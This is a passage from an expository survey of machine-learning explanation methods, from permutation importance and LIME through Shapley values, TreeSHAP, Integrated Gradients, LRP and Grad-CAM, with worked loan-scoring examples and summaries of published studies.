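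An analyst can also shuffle a feature and then retrain. The shuffled column is useless to the new model, which never has to extrapolate far from its training data. Hooker and colleagues tried this on hourly bike-rental records with 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary out-of-bag permutation but low after retraining. An analyst who kept only the top features from the permutation ranking might have chosen temperature instead of year and lost accuracy.

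Retraining on shuffled features can still produce too many false alarms. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues added useless features that were correlated with the real ones and tested whether the extra features improved the predictions. The test should have given a false alarm in about 5% of trials. When the comparison model was trained on shuffled copies, the rate was often far higher, especially with many useless features, because shuffling had also destroyed their correlation with the real ones. With conditional replacements, the rate stayed near 5%. Hooker and colleagues therefore regard conditional replacement followed by retraining as the best standard, although it requires both extra models.

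### Scoring features in groups

Conditional permutation and LOCO can give low scores to every feature in a group of similar features, even if the group is indispensable. In the table's example with r = 0.9, the two features' LOCO scores add up to 608. Removing both features would raise the loss by the variance of their joint contribution, which is 40² × (2 + 2 × 0.9) = 6,080. Hooker and colleagues point out that this figure cannot be determined from any set of single-feature scores, and recommend removing or shuffling correlated features together.

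A joint shuffle of the two income columns moves each applicant's two entries together to another applicant. The entries still agree, so there are no off-data inputs, and the two columns together score 3,200 whether their weights are 40 and 0, 20 and 20, or 140 and −100.

The analyst has to choose the groups, and that choice affects the ranking. *Relative feature importance*, which Ewald and colleagues also cover, falls between plain and conditional permutation. It preserves a feature's dependence on only the other features the analyst selects. A doctor could use it to ask whether one blood test adds anything to three cheaper ones, whatever else is in the model.

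### Training data or test data

Permutation importance works on any data with known outcomes, but scores from the training data can reward memorisation. Take a fully grown tree for the loan data with the meaningless serial number. Suppose that it splits on income and bankruptcy first, and then on the serial number until each training applicant has a separate leaf. In a large dataset, the average permutation scores are:

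| Data | Income | Bankruptcy | Serial number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training applicants | 5,700 | 1,764 | 5,000 |
| New applicants | 3,200 | 1,568 | 0 |

On the training data, the tree reproduces the noise in each applicant's own outcome. Shuffling the serial number replaces that noise with another applicant's, which adds 2 × 2,500 to the loss. For new applicants, the tree's predictions contain another applicant's noise with or without the shuffle, so the serial number has an importance of 0.

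Breiman avoided this problem by using out-of-bag cases, and Ewald and colleagues kept 30% of their simulated data for scoring. Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can also give accurate scores if the class of possible models is simple enough for the size of the dataset. This guarantee is of little use for trees that grow until every case has its own leaf.

### Repeats and error bars

Software often reports the average and standard deviation of the scores from several shuffles. Suppose a test set of 1,000 applicants includes 20 with a bankruptcy. If a shuffle gives all 20 bankruptcy entries to people who had none, the score for bankruptcy is 1,600, ignoring noise. If one entry goes to someone who already had a bankruptcy, the score is 1,520. Averaging over many shuffles, such as the 50 that Ewald and colleagues used, removes most of this variation.

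Repeating the shuffle can't remove the chance variation in which applicants are in the test set. With 15 bankruptcies among the 1,000 applicants, the average score would be 1,182, and with 25 it would be 1,950. Both counts are quite likely when the true rate is 2%. An error bar based only on repeated shuffles is therefore too narrow for a claim about applicants in general. Fisher and colleagues account for this variation by repeating the calculation on bootstrap samples of the data.

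Training adds more uncertainty, because another sample or another random starting point can produce a model that predicts equally well but uses different features. A common response is to train several models and average their importance scores. Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging the models' predictions instead and then scoring the combined model once. Averaging scores makes them more stable, but leaves in place the bias that comes from the errors of each model. For LOCO with squared error, they show that combining B models multiplies this part of the error by

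ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

where ρ is the correlation between the models' outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would leave 55% of it.

They tested both approaches on blood samples from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a British health study. Ten boosted-tree models predicted body mass index from the 50 proteins, out of 2,922, most strongly associated with it. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the single models. Two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, stood out in its LOCO scores. When they averaged the ten models' scores instead, the error bars largely overlapped with zero.

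In their simulations, the choice made a clear difference for LOCO but hardly any for conditional permutation. LOCO subtracts the losses of two separately trained models, each with its own errors. Conditional permutation uses the same model before and after permuting the feature, so much of the model's error cancels out.

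## How can one prediction be explained without looking inside the model?

A lender who turns down an applicant with a score of 440 may have to explain that score, and a global ranking helps little. Income ranks first for the loan model as a whole, but this applicant has a high income and a bankruptcy. The simplest local measure is how much the score changes when one feature is changed and the others stay the same. Removing the bankruptcy would add 200 points, and replacing the high income with a low one would subtract 80.

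Changing one feature at a time works badly when features interact. Take the model f = 8·x₁·x₂, where each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1) the prediction is 8, and setting either feature to 0 lowers it to 0. Each feature therefore seems to account for all 8 points, for a total of 16. At (0, 0), changing either feature alone doesn't change the prediction, so both would score 0.

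LIME and Shapley values avoid this problem by changing several features at once. They are the most popular local, model-agnostic measures. *Rule of Thumb* counts more than 100,000 citations for LIME and SHAP together.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates a model near one input with a small linear model, the surrogate. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the method has five steps:

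1. *Divide* the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of similar pixels in a photograph. Each part becomes a yes-or-no variable that equals 1 in the original input.
2. *Perturb* the input by switching off a random selection of parts, thousands of times. A word disappears and a patch turns grey.
3. *Query* the model on every altered input.
4. *Weight* each altered input z by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
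5. *Fit* a linear model with at most K nonzero weights to the predictions. These weights are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered inputs, z′ is the yes-or-no version of z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Here the penalty is 0 for up to K nonzero weights and infinite for more. An exact solution would require a search through every set of K parts. LIME instead selects K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then refits their weights.

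*LIME*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, explains one prediction by a spam filter for YouTube comments. The filter classified "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as spam. In five versions of the comment with some words removed, the predicted probability of spam was 0.99 when "channel!" was present and 0.17 when it was removed. LIME gave "channel!" a weight of 6.2 and the other words it listed a weight of 0.

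For the loan applicant with a score of 440, the two parts are the high income and the bankruptcy. Switching off the first produces a low income, and switching off the second removes the bankruptcy. The surrogate

560 + 80 × (high income) − 200 × (bankruptcy)

matches all four possible scores exactly, so LIME's weights are +80 and −200 for any reasonable width.

Most models are not linear, so Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's weights identify the right features. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, and limited them to ten words per review so that they knew which words each model used. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average. A method that deleted one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because a single deletion often left the prediction unchanged.

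They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all of the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. They showed ten of its classifications to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same photographs, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of the students may have looked harder the second time, but the change is large.

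LIME can only assign importance to the parts chosen in the first step. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No single patch accounts for that label, so an explanation in terms of patches can't show why the model produced it.

### How width and sampling change the result

The width σ determines what counts as near. With the formula above, an altered input at a distance of 1 has a weight of 0.17 when σ = 0.75, practically 1 when σ = 100, and about 10⁻⁴⁴ when σ = 0.1. Different widths can produce different slopes, each correct at its own scale. For example, Greenwell and Boehmke's simulated data include the U-shaped curve 20(x₃ − 0.5)². At x₃ = 0.6, a straight line fitted to a very narrow neighbourhood has a slope of 4, but one fitted to the whole range from 0 to 1 has a slope of 0.

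The Python version of LIME sets the width for tabular data to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar objects that nobody has a good way to find the best width and that it is unclear where the 0.75 comes from. In his example, a different width reverses the explanation.

*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood for a random forest trained on chemical measurements of wines. At a width of 0.1, every feature had a weight of zero, even though a complex model should be easier to imitate in a smaller neighbourhood. This happens because LIME draws its altered inputs without regard to the width and weights them afterwards. If the width is very small, almost all the weight falls on the original input, and a constant can fit a single point perfectly. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

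Their version draws the altered inputs at a distance that matches the width and weights them equally. As the width shrinks, the feature weights approach the model's slopes at that point. This helps with smooth models but not with forests, whose predictions are flat between splits, so most slopes are zero. It also can't handle text, since a word is either present or absent.

Theoretical work has found further problems with LIME even for linear models, where the right answer is obvious. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a slightly simplified version of LIME. They proved that its average weights for a linear model are proportional to the model's slopes, as they should be, but that some widths can make an important feature disappear from the explanation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) found that in a version closer to the actual software, the weights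 for a linear model depend on the number of bins but not on the width.

By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into bins and checks whether a value falls into the same bin as the original. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the original value is 1. With four bins, the original's bin runs from 0 to 5. The feature averages 2.5 inside that bin and about −0.8 outside it, so a linear model's average predictions differ between the two. With five bins, the original's bin runs from −2 to 2, and the feature averages 0 both inside and outside it. LIME then gives the feature a weight of zero, however strongly the linear model depends on it.

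Random sampling can also make LIME's explanations vary. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to it, but Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) tested this in *S-LIME* (a different method with the same name) by running LIME 100 times on a single prediction of a 500-tree forest for breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 altered inputs and selected five features, but only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

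Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to decide how many samples are enough. Each time the lasso chooses between the two leading features, their method tests whether the same feature would probably lead in a new sample. If not, it draws more samples. For example, if the gap between the features in 1,000 samples has a p-value of 0.2 and the target is 0.05, the method increases the sample size to about 3,800. The sample size also needs an upper limit, because no number of samples can separate two features that matter equally.

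Fixing the random seed makes a LIME result repeatable but no less arbitrary. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that the sampling scheme, kernel width and sample size are still under discussion, and that many altered inputs are too far from the original to carry any information about its neighbourhood. Analysts who use LIME should therefore run it with several seeds and kernel widths, and report how well the surrogate fits.

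### The Shapley value of a feature

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing the idea to machine learning in 2010 and 2014. The idea became popular after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented the SHAP family of methods.

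For a prediction, the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the features in the set S have their actual values and the analyst fills in the others from the data. Then v(S) is the mean prediction when S is empty and the prediction itself when S contains every feature. The task is to divide the difference between these two values among the features.

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature is added, taken over all orders of adding the features one by one. In the model f = 8·x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), the average prediction v is 2 when neither feature is known, because one input in four gives 8 and the rest give 0. It is 4 when either feature is known to be 1, and 8 when both are. The feature added first therefore contributes 2 and the other contributes 4, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 3. The two Shapley values add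 up to 6, which is the prediction of 8 minus the mean of 2.

With M features, the general formula is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, for example, j comes first in 1/3 of the orders, comes after one particular feature but before the other in 1/6, and comes last in 1/3.

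The case for this formula rests on a proof of uniqueness. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list the four properties, or axioms, that only the Shapley value has:

- *Efficiency:* the shares add up to the whole gap.
- *Symmetry:* two features that contribute equally to every set get equal shares.
- *Dummy:* a feature that never changes v gets 0.
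- *Linearity:* if two games are added together, the shares add up too. The Shapley values for a forest are therefore the averages of those for its trees.

Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from different properties. One of these, *consistency*, requires that a feature's share not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features. Impurity importance in trees lacks this property.

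Both proofs show how to divide the gap for a given v, but they don't define what it means for a feature to be absent, which v depends on.

For the loan applicant with a score of 440, the calculation is short:

| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 596 |
| High income | 636 |
| Bankruptcy | 400 |
| Both | 440 |

Income adds 40 points and the bankruptcy subtracts 196, whichever is considered first, so these are their Shapley values. They add up to −156, the difference between this prediction (440) and the mean prediction (596). For any linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Aas and colleagues start from the mean prediction. Lundberg and Lee's printed version starts from the intercept, here 600, which would give a total of 444 instead of 440.

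LIME gives this applicant +80 and −200. The numbers diverge much further for an applicant with a high income and no bankruptcy:

| Applicant | Score | LIME: income, bankruptcy record | Shapley: income, bankruptcy record |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, bankruptcy | 440 | +80, −200 | +40, −196 |
| High income, no bankruptcy | 640 | +80, +200 | +40, +4 |

For the second applicant, LIME ranks the clean record first because a bankruptcy would lower the score by 200 points. The Shapley value ranks it last because 98% of applicants have a clean record, so it hardly sets this one apart from the average. A lender could reasonably want either comparison, but should tell the applicant which one it used.

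Aas and colleagues illustrate the difference between Shapley values and LIME with a driver's predicted crash risk. They write that Shapley values explain how this risk differs from the average for all drivers, while LIME explains how it differs from the average for similar drivers. This description of LIME is only loosely true when the surrogate uses yes-or-no parts, because LIME's weights then add up to the surrogate's prediction with every part switched on minus its prediction with every part switched off. For the first applicant, this is 440 − 560 = −120.

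### KernelSHAP

The exact formula needs v for every set of features, and there are 2ᴹ sets. Ten features have 1,024 sets, and thirty have more than a billion. KernelSHAP (also written Kernel SHAP), which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the shares from a sample of sets. It uses the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted regression:

1. Draw a number of sets S.
2. Estimate v(S) for each one. Keep the applicant's values for the features in S, take the remaining values from other rows of the data, and average the model's predictions.
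3. Weight each set by (M − 1) / [C × |S| × (M − |S|)], where C is the number of sets of that size.
4. Fit v(S) ≈ φ₀ + the sum of φⱼ over the features in S. Require an exact match for the empty set and the full set, whose weights are infinite.

In the example 8·x₁·x₂, the exact matches require φ₀ = 2 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 6. The two remaining sets each contain one feature, and they have equal weights and the same value, v = 4. The regression therefore minimises (2 − φ₁)² + (2 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 6, which gives 3 for each feature, as before.

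This is LIME's last step with different weights. LIME gives more weight to an altered input the more parts it shares with the original. The Shapley weights are high for sets that contain few or nearly all of the features. With ten features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.0014 for a set of five. Small sets show what a feature does alone, and large ones what it adds to nearly all the others. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights, together with squared error and no penalty for complexity, produce Shapley values, whereas LIME's default choices do not.

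Because the weights are so unequal, most sets hardly affect the result, and a sample drawn in proportion to the weights gives a good approximation. Lundberg and Lee found that sampling this way took fewer model runs than estimating each feature's share separately. It can still be slow, since one explanation with 500 sets and 100 rows of background data takes 50,000 predictions. For tree-based models, Tree SHAP avoids much of this work.

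### Two ways to fill in absent features

Step 2 of KernelSHAP takes the absent values from other rows regardless of the known values, which is called *marginal* or interventional filling-in. *Conditional* filling-in, also called observational, uses only values that fit the known ones, as in conditional permutation. The two give the same results when the features are independent. A third option is to take every absent value from a single reference input. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values.

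*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference between marginal and conditional filling-in with a model that returns x₁, applied to data in which x₂ always equals x₁. Their shared value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the model's average output is 0.5. At (1, 1) the output is 1, which leaves a gap of 0.5 to divide between the features. Marginal filling-in gives all of it to x₁. Conditional filling-in gives 0.25 to each feature, even though the model ignores x₂, because knowing either value determines the other.

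The lender with two income columns that always agree faces the same choice. For an applicant with a high income, the shares of the two columns are:

| Weights in the model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 | +40, 0 | +20, +20 |
| 20 and 20 | +20, +20 | +20, +20 |
| 140 and −100 | +140, −100 | +20, +20 |

Marginal shares show how each model uses its columns, but they rely on inputs that don't occur in the data. Conditional shares avoid such inputs, but they are the same for all three models because each real applicant gets the same score from all three.

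Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal filling-in. They reason that the thing being explained is a piece of software, and its inputs cause its output. To find out what one input does, an analyst should therefore set it and leave the others as they are, even if the corresponding quantities in the world move together. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should be defined with marginal averages instead.

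Aas and colleagues instead treat the conditional average as the target. They warn that marginal filling-in can give very wrong explanations when features depend on each other, even for a linear model. They extended KernelSHAP to estimate this dependence.

That estimation is the weak point of the conditional approach. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found the results highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose the loan records include the meaningless serial number, and the analyst fills in absent values only from records that match the known ones exactly. The only record with the applicant's serial number is the applicant's own, so the number alone yields the full prediction of 440. Its Shapley value is then −78, half of the gap, even though the model never uses it. A smoother estimate of the dependence avoids this but adds its own assumptions. *Computing Conditional Shapley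 Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the conditional distribution as usually unknown, and uses large models for tabular data to help estimate it.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both options have serious problems. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue instead that the choice depends on the purpose. As an example, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. The design nearly guarantees this result, because in a linear model a feature's marginal share is exactly the change from setting it to its mean. But the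 marginal ranking does match what a rejected applicant wants to know about the lender's model.

Their second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by their average absolute Shapley values. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional Shapley values give the dropped genes some credit. Marginal Shapley values had a similar effect when the model itself spread its weights over correlated genes.

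Conditional shares can also show that a model's features act as proxies for one it leaves out. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model but still received a conditional share, because it is correlated with features in the model. A lender could use the same method to check whether a score tracks a characteristic that the law bars it from using.

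Marginal filling-in and LIME both rely on a model's responses to artificial inputs. A developer can build a model that responds differently to artificial inputs than to real ones, which makes the explanations inaccurate for real inputs.

### Leaving out parts of a language model's prompt

An analyst can divide a language model's prompt into words, sentences or documents and treat each part as a feature. In *leave-out attribution*, the analyst deletes one part, runs the model again and measures how much less probable the original output becomes. The analyst scores the original output rather than generating a new one, because a new answer could have the same content in different words.

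Deleting one document at a time fails in the same way as changing one feature at a time. Suppose a model answers a question about the date of a treaty from three documents, and only the first two contain the date. The probability of the right answer is 0.9 if the prompt includes at least one of those two and 0.1 if it includes neither. Deleting any one document changes nothing, so all three score 0, whereas their Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0. But when an answer needs two documents together, such as one that names a king's mother and another that gives her birthplace, deleting either one removes the whole effect, so the two scores add up to twice the effect.

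Deleting several parts at once solves this but takes many more queries. For a prompt of 40 sentences, deleting one sentence at a time takes 40 extra queries, while trying every combination takes more than a trillion. According to *Rule of Thumb*, SHAP makes 500 extra queries per explanation by default, and LIME makes 5,000. Explaining 1,000 outputs therefore takes 500,000 calls with SHAP or 5 million with LIME, and the model's provider may charge for each call. Many commercial models also return only a yes or a no for a classification task. Few deletions change such an answer, so most parts of the prompt appear to have no effect.

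The paper's own method needs no extra queries to the language model. It collects outputs the language model has already produced and trains one additive model to predict them from the text with random parts hidden. A word scores highly if revealing it changes the additive model's prediction a lot. Unlike deletion, this does not show whether the word influences the language model's output, since a word can predict the output without influencing it.

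To compare the methods, the paper used a language model fine-tuned to predict the outcome of court appeals, and judgments in which people had marked the important passages. The measure of agreement is roughly the chance that a marked passage outranks an unmarked one, weighted by length:

| Method | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 |
| SHAP, 500 samples | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 |
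| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.47 |

SHAP did clearly better than LIME with a tenth of the queries. The narrow lead of the paper's own method is less informative, because the marks show what people consider important in a judgment, and the model may have relied on something else. An explanation that correctly showed the model relying on something people consider irrelevant would score poorly on this test.

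The court model also gives a single output per case, while a chatbot's answer may contain ten statements, each supported by a different part of the prompt. The analyst can reuse one set of shortened prompts for all ten, but has to measure the change in probability and fit a surrogate separately for each statement.

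## What does looking inside the model add to the explanation of one prediction?

For the loan applicant with a score of 440, KernelSHAP estimates the shares of income and bankruptcy by running the model on altered inputs. Anyone who can see the model's weights can work out the same shares by hand. With marginal filling-in, a linear model with intercept β₀ and coefficients β has

v(S) = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ (features in S) + Σ βᵢ × mean of xᵢ (all other features)

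Adding feature j to any set replaces its mean with its actual value and leaves everything else as it was, so v changes by

βⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

This change is the same whichever features came before, so it equals the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value. For the applicant, the Shapley values are again +40 and −196.

In this case, access to the internals saves work but doesn't change the scores. The same is true of some methods for trees and neural networks. Other methods produce scores that depend on how the model computes its output, which no number of queries could reveal.

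### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees without trying every set of features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) defines v(S) by a walk down the tree. The walk follows the applicant's own branch at a split on a feature in S. At any other split, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighting each by its share of the training cases. In the three-split loan tree, if only the bankruptcy is known, the walk takes both branches at the income split and reaches leaves with scores of 440 and 360. Their average is 400, the same v as in the earlier calculation.

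Repeating this walk for every set would be impractical with hundreds of features. But a leaf's weight in the average depends only on the features along the path to it, so the calculation for that leaf can ignore the rest. The Shapley formula weights a set only by its size, so sets of the same size can share one running total. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and updates these totals at each split. At each leaf, it removes the path's features from the totals one at a time to find what each adds.

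With T trees, at most L leaves per tree, a maximum depth of D and M features, the computation grows in proportion to T × L × D² instead of T × L × M × 2ᴹ. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, T × L × D² is about 2.3 million. With 333 features, 2ᴹ alone is more than 10¹⁰⁰.

One of Lundberg and colleagues' datasets has 333 features and covers 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease. They calculated how long model-agnostic sampling would take to explain the predictions for this dataset, allowing random variation with a standard deviation of 1% of the tenth-largest feature's impact. Basic explanations would have taken almost 2 CPU days (days of work for one processor). Interaction values, which also give credit to pairs of features, would have taken more than 3 CPU years, since 333 features form 55,278 pairs. TreeSHAP is several orders of magnitude faster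 for models of moderate size, and its results have no sampling variation. For a single patient, though, sampling is often fast enough.

The older Tree Interpreter considers only the order in which features occur on the path. For example, suppose a tree for 8·x₁·x₂ splits on x₁ first. Along the path to (1, 1), the average prediction rises from 2 to 4 and then to 8, so Tree Interpreter gives 2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂. TreeSHAP gives each feature 3.

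TreeSHAP's values are exact for its own definition of v, which only approximates the conditional average. If the lender's tree splits only on the first of the two matching income columns, the walk can't use the second. The second column then gets 0 instead of the half that conditional filling-in gives it. The software also has an option that treats the features as independent.

### Gradients

For a neural network, software can compute the gradient of the output with respect to every input in one backward pass. Changing the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time would take 10,000 predictions.

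A gradient describes how a very small change in a feature affects the prediction. In the loan model, it is 40 for income and −200 for bankruptcy, whether or not the applicant has a bankruptcy. A common variant, *gradient × input*, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, so an applicant without a bankruptcy gets 0 for that feature.

Both versions fail where the output is flat. The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, so the only input scores 0 although the output is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue against plain gradients. They write it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where *ReLU* is a standard component of neural networks that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. In a credit model that stops rewarding income above some cap, income would likewise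 score 0 for everybody above the cap.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to average the gradient along a straight line from a reference x′ to the actual input x:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − xⱼ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In practice, software averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line. For min(x, 1) with a reference of 0 and an input of 3, the slope is 1 over the first third of the line and 0 over the rest, so the average slope is 1/3. Multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives a score of 1. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′).

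Shapley values that use a single reference have the same total as Integrated Gradients but can divide it differently among the features. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley calculation changes one feature at a time and averages over both orders. In either order, the first change adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each feature gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these results is "somewhat subjective".

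The choice of reference matters too. For the applicant with a score of 440, the scores are:

| Reference | Income | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (s = 0, b = 0.02) | +40 | −196 |
| Low income, no bankruptcy | +80 | −200 |
| High income, no bankruptcy | 0 | −200 |

The first row matches the Shapley values and the second matches LIME's weights. For images, the reference is often a black image. A black pixel then always scores 0, because xⱼ − xⱼ′ is 0, even if the network recognises a crow by its black feathers.

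Gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *implementation invariance*. With enough queries, an analyst could approximate either score without seeing inside the network.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity of *relevance* that has to stay the same from layer to layer. Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

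relevance from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, aᵢ is the output of neuron i, and wᵢₖ is the weight on the connection between the two neurons.

Take a network with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Neuron A computes ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) = 4, neuron B computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) = 4, and the output is A + 2B = 12. The backward pass goes as follows:

1. The output starts with a relevance of 12. A contributed 4 and B contributed 8, so they get 4 and 8.
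2. The inputs contributed 6 and −2 to A, so A passes 6 to x₁ and −2 to x₂.
3. The inputs contributed 2 each to B, so B passes 4 to each of them.
4. In total, x₁ gets 10 and x₂ gets 2, which add up to 12.

Gradient × input gives the same result, because near this input the output equals 5x₁ + 2x₂. The two methods agree for every ReLU network without constant terms, as long as LRP uses this basic rule. If a neuron's positive and negative contributions almost cancel, its shares become huge, so practical versions of LRP add a small number to the denominator.

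Other operations need other rules, and the results can depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x₁·x₂·x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4. A common rule for products splits the relevance equally between two factors. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4 = 24, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 gives 8 to each input in both cases.

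They also built two networks for recognising handwritten digits that shared their weights and computed the same function, but did the multiplications in a different order. The relevance scores of the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. A user could hardly learn anything from this difference, since the order of multiplication does not affect any prediction.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions of an image instead of single pixels. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers produce *feature maps*, small grids that record where in the image a pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe these steps:

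1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer. In the networks they used, each map has 14 × 14 cells.
2. Choose a class, such as "cat", and compute the gradient of its score y with respect to every cell.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get the map's weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to 0, so that the heatmap is ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ).
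5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Suppose one map responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to snow and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with values of 4 for ears and 0 for snow gets a score of 2. A cell with values of 0 for ears and 5 for snow gets −1, which is set to 0.

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its heatmap for "cat" covers only the cat. *Guided Backpropagation* computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its heatmaps are sharper, but those for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation heatmaps to produce one that is both sharp and class-specific.

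Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each heatmap and compared it with the true position of the object. The error rate for the network's first choice of class was 57% with Grad-CAM and 61% with plain gradients. Both figures include the 30% of images that the network misclassified. This test measures whether a heatmap finds the object, but the network may have used other parts of the image. A correct heatmap for the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would have highlighted the snow and failed the test.

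### Randomising the network's weights

An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without a trained network, so a heatmap that does the same is little evidence of what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on that learning. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

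Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their heatmaps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps stayed the same even when the whole network was random. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were mixed. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible after many more layers were randomized. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a reference, so parts of the input image remain visible in the heatmap.

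In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. Each image combined several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. A useful heatmap should highlight the object that determines the label and look different for a random network. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version of the test, so the paper found no reason in such tests to prefer either method.

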